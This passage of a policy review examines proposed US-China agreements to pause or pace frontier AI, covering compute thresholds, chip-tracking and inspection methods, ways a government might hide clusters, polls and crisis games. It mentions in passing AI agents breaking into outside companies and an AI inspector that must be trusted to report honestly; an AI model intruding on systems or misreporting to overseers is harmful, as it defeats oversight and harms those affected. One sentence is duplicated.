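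Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, don't expect a treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to make a deal in person after an AI accident kills many people, but they warn that the United States couldn't yet verify that China was complying.

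Some arms agreements have avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles by simple majorities in both houses. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal didn't go to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier to conclude but also easier for the next president to leave. If the Harris brothers are right about the accident, leaders will have very little time to choose the design of an agreement, so a draft could be useful even if nobody would sign it today.

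### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

Slower AI development could delay medical cures and economic growth. IFP proposes using the spare computing power to expand the use of existing AI. Under the hardwired pause, people would keep access to the approved models. MIRI would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but it accepts that some benefits would be lost under its treaty.

These replies are convincing for a pause of a few months. Over ten years or more, some people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and wider use of older models wouldn't save all of them. Whether a long pause is worth those deaths depends mostly on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose better AI would save five million lives a year, and a one-year pause would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save eight million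 lives on average and lose five million. If it cut the chance by only 0.05 points, it would lose more lives than it saved, and nobody can estimate the risk of extinction nearly that precisely.

A body that can stop AI research anywhere would have a great deal of power. MIRI's treaty would let officials track chips, monitor training and question scientists, and two governments would control the rules. The draft acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. Narrow legal powers, openness and shared control between countries would reduce the danger.

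This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies would see the treaty as creating a new surveillance system to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under a halt, the same as under today's light regulation. A conditional agreement has an advantage because officials wouldn't gain their strongest powers until the warning signs appeared.

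### Secret state projects

A government could sign an agreement to limit AI development and secretly break it. Defenders of a limit reply that such a government would struggle to get the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and nobody today could build a hidden factory able to make frontier AI chips. Governments could therefore track production, or halt it at any factory they couldn't track.

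Chips that a government hid before the agreement are a greater concern. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country might use a small secret cluster to develop better training methods, then apply them on larger, monitored machines. Checking known chips can't rule out research on hidden ones. How well inspectors could find these secret sites depends partly on engineering.

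A secret project's chance of catching up also depends on its size. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI does, so a hidden Chinese project would have only a fraction of what one American company uses openly. It might still overtake an American industry that had stopped completely for years, but it would have much more trouble catching up if a limit only slowed the leaders down.

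### A rush when the limit lifts

Chips and better training methods can accumulate while an agreement bars developers from using them. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and training methods became three times as efficient, developers would have four times as many chips and methods nine times as efficient after a two-year pause. They could then increase effective compute 36-fold almost at once. The AI Futures Project has warned that unused compute could cause very fast progress when an agreement ends.

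*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses for 12 months and learns nothing about safety while its computing power grows. Waiting adds some risk because the laboratory still has an AI model that could cause harm. Afterwards, the laboratory spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous stages because it progresses faster. If it pauses at the start, the wait adds 0.028 to the total modelled risk, and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The two effects are equal for a pause that begins in month 12.8, and a pause that begins later increases total risk.

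This result favours an early pause, but it doesn't settle the objection. In the model, the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to speed. People who fear a rush think hurried developers make disproportionately more mistakes. If so, catching up quickly could add risk. On the other hand, researchers would presumably learn something about safety during a real pause, which the example leaves out.

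Designers of an agreement can also stop the surplus from building up. The hardwired pause would shrink the stock of training chips, and MIRI's ban on research would slow the improvement in methods. A ceiling on training would do neither by itself. Ideas might still accumulate under the hardwired pause, because people could use approved models to help design better training methods to use after it ended.

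The other remedy is to lift the limit gradually. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest models in June 2026, then restored access in stages that depended on evidence. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that existing rules for stopping AI contain almost no provisions for this kind of reopening. A treaty could raise its limit in the same way. Instead of making a 36-fold jump, developers could take three steps of about 3.3 times each and pass a new set of tests before each step.

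## Technical studies of how an agreement could be checked

Every design for limiting AI development, even mutual sabotage, assumes that governments can find out what their rivals are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on this problem lists what governments would need to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Engineers have proposed many ways to learn this without relying on anyone's claims. Most of their studies describe designs rather than tests of working equipment, so they are better evidence of what might be possible than of what would work against a government determined to cheat.

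Much of this work builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Under Shavit's plan, AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory. Developers would keep records showing how their training produced those weights, and inspectors would check the saved copies against these records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed. The plan exempts people's own computers and lets developers keep their models and data private.

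### Why inspectors would count chips

An AI developer needs chips, electricity, data, training methods and skilled staff. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that inspectors could account for chips less intrusively than for electricity or training methods. Electricity has many other uses, and a description of a new training method takes up almost no space. By contrast, advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, and they use a lot of power. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

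Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's rules begin. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes 4 × 10^14. A run at the threshold would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips drawing some 32 MW.

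### How a compute threshold goes out of date

That number of chips falls quickly if developers need only a third as much compute each year as they did the year before to reach the same ability. The figures below are illustrative and leave out improvements in the chips themselves, which would reduce the number further.

| Years after the agreement | Compute for the same ability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
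|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,700 | 11 MW |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| **5** | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 | 0.13 MW |

After three years, a developer with about 1,200 chips could match the model the agreement had banned without breaking any rule, because it would use one twenty-seventh of the threshold.

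Governments could lower the threshold as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already revise the threshold in the EU AI Act without full approval from the European Parliament. But two rival governments would have to agree on each change, unless they fixed a schedule in advance. Choosing the first threshold could also be hard. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If methods improved threefold each year, that gap would represent about six years of progress.

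A lower threshold also gives inspectors many more places to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They think verification could instead help governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. That purpose suits an agreement on the pace of development better than a permanent ban.

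### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to check how owners use their declared chips and search for undeclared ones. The intrusiveness ratings in this table are approximate.

| Method | What it could reveal | How intrusive it is | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Chips that disappear or move to an undeclared site | Low | Fairly simple for new chips, harder for existing ones |
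| **Satellites and power records** | Large undeclared data centres | Low for satellites, moderate for power records | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Undeclared chips, tampering, or machines running when they should be off | High | Usable now if the host country agrees |
| **Sensors and network taps** | Work that doesn't match what the owner declared | Low for sensors, high for taps | Pilot projects |
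| **Re-running a sample of work** | False records of training | High without a secure place to do it | Research, with some pilot work |
| **On-chip mechanisms** | Which code, data and model a chip used | High, unless the data stay encrypted | Some features exist but aren't secure enough |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Any breach that staff know about | Moderate | Usable now, with uncertain results |

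A chip registry would record the owner and location of every AI chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample in person. Registering new chips should be fairly simple because so few factories make them, but registering existing chips would be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. After further tracing, something like a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

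Epoch AI traced about 78% of the chips to their owners, but that figure doesn't cover where the chips are. Governments would probably do much better, because they can demand sales, customs and tax records that a research group can't see. But Krueger and his co-authors expect governments to find 99.9% of the chips, which is far more than the public evidence supports.

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without the host country's permission. In a 2025 test, the researcher Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Large sites have distinctive cooling towers, while a site with 1,000 H100s uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A satellite could probably spot the 32,000-chip site in the example above, but within two years the same run might fit in an ordinary-looking building.

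Electricity companies' records could reveal some smaller sites, because data centres use power at a steady rate. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily, and the host country would have to share the records.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government tried, outsiders couldn't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the top of that range would be hard to conceal. The example run would need a site within that range today. The paper also finds that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones, and predicts that detecting hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds come down.

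Inspectors inside a data centre could count chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. The IAEA uses similar methods at nuclear sites, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests they could guide the design of AI checks. Inspectors would also want to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such visits but never have, so the same right in an AI agreement might achieve little by itself.

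Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that, when inspectors can't tell, the owner switch the chips off and the inspectors verify that they stay off. That would work for halting AI development but not for pacing it. IFP warns that without better verification technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

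### Checking what the chips are doing

Engineers could attach sensors to machines in a data centre to measure their power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Training a model and running it for customers produce different patterns, so the readings might show which was happening, and whether the chips were doing more work than the owner had declared. Sensors reveal little about a developer's secrets, but they are imprecise enough that a small amount of forbidden work could go undetected.

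Network taps provide more detail by recording a random sample of the data that passes between machines. Inspectors would compare the sample with the work the developer said it was doing. The fastest connections run between chips that are close together, and engineers would have to redesign some of that hardware to tap them. Taps further away are easier to install but capture less of the data. Inspectors couldn't interpret encrypted data unless the developer shared the key.

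A country would worry that a rival's sensors or taps contained hidden spying equipment. To guard against this, the two governments could agree on one simple design, take apart a random sample of the devices and keep them all off the internet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that engineers might design and install such devices with as little as several months of focused work, partly because the devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They estimate that precise checks could require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip, and they say that researchers haven't fully solved how to interpret the readings.

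Inspectors could also re-run part of a developer's declared work and see whether they got the same result. In Shavit's plan, they would take a saved copy of the weights, ask for the matching records and repeat a short stretch of training. Suppose 5% of a developer's records were false and a check always recognised a false one. An inspector who checked 60 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% of the records were false, that chance would drop to 45%, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to bring it back to 95%.

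Sampling therefore works well against large breaches and less well against small ones. Real checks are also less reliable than the example assumes. Repeating a training run gives only approximately the same result, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and researchers are still working on how to recognise records fabricated by a developer. Inspectors would also need to check often, because slow detection makes cheating more tempting.

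On-chip mechanisms would come closest to showing exactly what a chip had done. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved basic software. *Confidential computing* lets a program use data without revealing it to the computer's operators. Together, they could produce a signed record of the code and data used to make each model. Chips could also be designed to block work that broke the rules, though whoever controlled that mechanism would have power over another country's computers.

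Several companies already offer or plan confidential computing on AI chips. Harack and colleagues think this could allow checks to start fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to defeat the current versions. They note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related security features from Intel and AMD in 2024, and that manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a chip after making it. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, the likely attacker would be a government with its own engineers and physical possession of the chips, so it seems safer to assume that Baker and colleagues are right. New security features would avoid some of these flaws, but chips with those features would take years to make up much of the world's supply.

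### What staff could reveal

A government could check compliance without new hardware by relying on the people who build AI models. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors companies named in papers on their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice a breach, such as maintenance staff and suppliers.

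If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%. Automation therefore makes verification harder, because fewer people know enough to report a breach as AI does more of the work. Both percentages overstate the chance of a report, since a government would choose loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely.

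Whistleblowers need a safe way to contact inspectors and a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a similar scheme for AI, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview staff with an official from the host country present to prevent misconduct, though the official's presence might discourage honest answers.

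National intelligence agencies could look for breaches without the other government's permission. The IAEA has often learned of secret nuclear work this way. However, an intelligence agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, which makes it harder to convince the agreement's other members.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

An inspector who could read a developer's code and copy its model weights could give a rival country everything it needed to catch up. A foreign inspector would be more independent of the company than an embedded evaluator, but would also have more reason to steal its code and weights.

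Harack and colleagues propose a way to test a model without showing it to the inspector. It uses *cryptographic commitments*, which are short codes calculated from computer files. A code reveals nothing about what is in the file, but it lets people confirm later that nobody has changed the file. The process would work like this:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre calculates commitments for the code, data and weights as it works, and the inspector keeps them.
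2. The developer later sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the files match the commitments and then run the inspector's tests.
4. The inspector receives only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". The tests can stay secret from the developer.

Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides might share control of such a building. The inspecting country would supply and protect the computers so that it could trust the results, while the developer's country would control everything that left the building, including data and people. American and Soviet negotiators solved a simpler version of this problem by restricting what the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk could examine.

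Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. Some of the components exist, such as confidential computing, which the UK AI Security Institute has used in a pilot project to run private safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Building a neutral data centre that could protect military or commercial secrets from two great powers would be much harder, and Harack and colleagues list it among the areas that need more research.

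Another proposal is to have an AI model inspect the developer's confidential files, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of them. This would allow more flexible questions than a fixed test. But both countries would have to trust the model to notice a breach and report it honestly, and safety researchers are still learning to measure these abilities.

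### Limits on automated AI research

Many supporters of pacing most want to slow automated AI research, but counting chips is least useful for limiting it, because the same chips can serve customers or run AI systems that do research. To check compliance with Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, an inspector would need to know which model was running and what it was working on.

AI research can use far less hardware than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with around half of those methods using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small.

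A small secret team would still eventually need more chips to test its ideas, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Training a frontier model with the ideas that worked would take even more chips. Inspectors monitoring the large clusters could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop the secret research, but it could keep the results out of the largest models.

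Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. For companies that declare their work, he thinks automated methods are the most promising. A program could read the company's code, or screen what people ask its models to do, and alert a human inspector only if it found forbidden research. Companies already screen requests for some kinds of misuse and could fairly easily add AI research, but proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every relevant chip would be very difficult.

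The program would also need a clear definition of forbidden research, which is hard to write because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. If the definition were vague, the program would either miss a lot of forbidden research or constantly interrupt permitted work.

The best time to start verifying a limit on AI research is before AI can do most of that research. A secret project currently needs both chips and people with rare skills. Once a model can replace those people, the project needs only the model and enough chips to run it. Scher notes that automation could also make verification easier, because governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. That helps only with systems the inspectors know about. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

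### How soon the tools could be ready

IFP reported in August 2026 that none of the main technical methods was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them, even by some optimistic counts. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading family of verification devices. For comparison, a single rack of the newest AI servers can cost more than $3 million.

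Some teams have begun to build equipment. Amodo is working on a pilot, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that combines network taps with re-running declared work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's description of the two projects includes no detection rates or false-alarm counts, so it is evidence of progress in building the tools but not of how well they work.

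IFP proposes a competition as a tougher test. Each team would get a small cluster of real AI chips and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Organisers would award prizes to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another team had cheated. The results would be more convincing than an inventor's own trial, because the participants would have a reason to look for weaknesses. IFP also wants companies and the US government to build a complete data centre that outsiders can verify, and to have intelligence agencies try to defeat its checks.

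Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic and included rapid improvement in training methods. They expect verification of detailed rules on AI weapons to remain limited even then, which is a poor sign for the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

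A compute threshold could become much harder to enforce over five years. In the illustrative table, a run that needs 32,000 chips at the start would need only about 130 five years later. Inspectors might have excellent tools for checking known data centres and still be unable to find a hidden one large enough for such a run. Governments that wanted a limit sooner would have to begin with intrusive inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers, and add technical checks as engineers showed that they worked.

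Cheaper monitoring could help an agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause that becomes harder to sustain as the world's computing power grows, because a secret project can reach the frontier sooner and leave other countries less time to respond. In the model, cooperation could last until month 25.5 if both countries carried out verified safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. The exact dates depend on the model's assumptions, but the results suggest that research on verification could help governments reach an agreement and make it last months longer.

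## Opinion surveys, expert forecasts and simulation exercises

Even with better inspection tools, leaders would want a limit on AI development only if they had some reason to think that voters would accept it and that the other side would keep to it. Pollsters, forecasters and designers of crisis games have looked for evidence on both points, though their participants have nothing at stake.

### How far people want to slow down

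The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

That doesn't mean 64% want a halt. On 13–15 September, the firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue because of its benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51%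 in Britain. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% in the United States chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. The first option combines two opinions, since someone could want a pause without thinking that AI is good enough. It also doesn't specify whether other countries would pause too.

Fewer people choose to stop AI development when surveys also let them choose to slow it down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Americans had four options: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

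Support for banning more powerful AI systems depends on the alternative offered. In June the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Quoting only the second result could make a ban look far more popular than it is. Most Americans seem to want something closer to pacing than to a halt.

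Politico's poll began the day after Amodei published his September essay, so some of the answers may reflect a burst of alarming news. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March.

### What changes when the question mentions China

Several American pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against speed in AI development. Gallup's question didn't mention a rival, but Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Napolitan News (2026) and America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, all mentioned China.

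| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Gallup** | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| **Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters** | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
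| **Napolitan News, March 2026, 1,000 registered voters** | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead, or limited regulation | 33% strict, 43% limited |
| **America's New Majority Project, undated** | Policies for developing AI as quickly as possible | 19% at first, 33% after considering the threat of China leading |

How the polls presented China explains much of the difference between the second and third. Fox News presented China as a reason to go faster, and most voters weren't persuaded. Napolitan News presented a Chinese lead in AI as a possible result of being careful, and support for strict rules fell to a third. The answer options also differed in wording, and "limited" regulation sounds safer than "rapid" development.

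America's New Majority Project made the cleanest comparison because it asked people the same question before and after they considered only one side's argument. Even then, two-thirds didn't choose the fastest option. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute had tested five wordings of the "better us than China" argument on 1,118 Americans, and most rejected each one, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

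In the AP-NORC poll, 81% of Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 45% said the same about competing with other countries. Interfax reports that 63% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats considered that competition highly important. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that in several of the six countries Politico surveyed, more people accepted than rejected falling behind if it made AI development safer.

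None of the options in the table would have China slow down as well, so the responses measure support for restraint by only one country, which is harder to defend than restraint by both.

### Support for international rules

The best evidence that includes China comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, which varied in three ways:

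- The proposal would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- "Government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop it.
- It would regulate AI at the "national level" or the "international level".

The proposals' features varied at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People chose a proposal about 56% of the time if it favoured safety and 44% if it favoured innovation. They also preferred international to national rules, but by only about three percentage points.

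That small preference for international rules appeared in five of the seven countries, but not in the United States or China, the two that matter most for frontier AI. The 2,012 Americans had no clear preference, and the 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their government says that the United Nations should have a central role. The Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was also too small to rule out chance.

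 In China, the preference for safety over innovation was also too small to rule out chance.

The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so the responses are little evidence of how people would view a limit on training. However, people preferred international rules more strongly for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously affect others. Their preference might be similarly strong for frontier AI, but this is a guess.

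Americans also divide by party on whether to work with other governments on AI. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Distrust of the Chinese Communist Party is common in both parties. America's New Majority Project reports that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, don't trust it to comply with an agreement limiting AI development.

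Distrust doesn't always stop people from supporting a treaty. The University of Maryland asked Americans to consider arguments for and against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. Most people never use such weapons, though, and they might feel differently about a treaty that delayed products they use every day.

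Survey respondents can support a treaty without giving anything up. If a real treaty came before Congress, companies would campaign over its terms, and voters would weigh it against their other concerns. President Trump has kept opposing a slowdown even though most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

### Surveys of researchers

AI researchers were more divided than the public when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace's team asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. This question comes closer than the American polls to measuring support for an international agreement, because it assumes that no project would fall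 behind the others. But the answers are three years old and came before AI agents broke into outside companies.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The researchers placed high trust in international organisations and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. However, researchers who trust the United Nations would not necessarily let its inspectors read their code.

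The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have more recent experience, but they chose to sign, so their views may differ from those of their colleagues.

### Why forecasts of an agreement are hard to score

A forecast needs *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether it came true. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether the United States and China would reach an agreement on AI by the end of November. The answer would depend on the criteria:

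- If both governments had to publish matching accounts of a commitment, the answer would be yes, because of the September dialogue and incident channel.
- If they had to sign a joint text, it would apparently be no.
- If they had to limit the training of AI models, it would be no.

A forecaster could therefore be right about "an agreement" without having foreseen anything that slowed development.

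Binding treaties are also rare, which makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster gives a treaty a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. Five years without a treaty would be only modest evidence for the lower figure, because that would happen about 90% of the time if the yearly chance were 2%, and 59% of the time if it were 10%.

The Harris brothers' prediction that Trump and Xi will make a deal after a deadly AI accident is even harder to score, because the accident may never happen and the brothers attached no probability to their prediction. Such predictions are more useful for their reasoning than as estimates of what will happen.

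### Crisis exercises

Simulation exercises show how people behave when making decisions under pressure. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as government leaders and company executives while AI grows more powerful. They decide how to use their resources and whether to compete or cooperate, and they can make some moves in secret. A game usually has four to 12 players and lasts about four hours, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Players have included doctoral students in AI and people at leading AI companies.

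*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 simulation games about AI races over four years. They repeatedly saw races destabilize the situation and company interests conflict with national ones. Players reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to maintain them. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game, but this doesn't establish that a crisis makes agreement more likely.

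Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) interpreted the games as support for fears that competition would lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The games are weaker evidence than this implies because their designers decided how dangerous a race would be, so some of the result comes from the rules, as it does in formal models of races. Facilitators' impressions are also a poor basis for estimating how often real governments would cooperate, although they are useful for noticing patterns.

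In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, all players are on the same side. They act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and must recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. Rich Girven of RAND reports that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on 52 runs, which works out at about 13 players a run.

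*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before a crisis began. These priorities now look sensible. Faster analysis and a response plan would also help American officials use the incident channel with Beijing. A separate scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning.

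These exercises can't show whether the United States and China would reach an agreement, because the players advise only one government. The organisers ask for an American response, so it isn't surprising that many of the results are actions the American government could take on its own.

Some European exercises have involved officials closer to real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers after criminals had used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Their experience makes the discussion more realistic, but they don't face the political, military or diplomatic consequences that real ministers would.

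### Where the results disagree

The public and researchers seem to disagree about how fast AI should develop. Most Americans wanted development to slow down in 2026, whereas slightly more researchers favoured faster progress than slower in 2023. The gap may partly reflect what happened between 2023 and 2026, so a new survey of researchers would be more useful than further analysis of the old one.

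The people who ran *Intelligence Rising* considered international cooperation crucial to reducing catastrophic risk, but American and Chinese survey respondents showed no preference for international regulation over national regulation. American support for national rules is much stronger. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Public opinion therefore gives American politicians a better reason to move from company promises to national law than from national law to a treaty.

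Polls and games both suggest that trust is a problem. Most Americans doubt that China would comply with an agreement, and players who reached agreements had trouble keeping them. Neither result shows how people would react to an agreement with reliable inspections. A survey could test this by asking Americans and Chinese people whether they would accept a limit on their own country's developers if inspectors confirmed that the other country was following the same limit.
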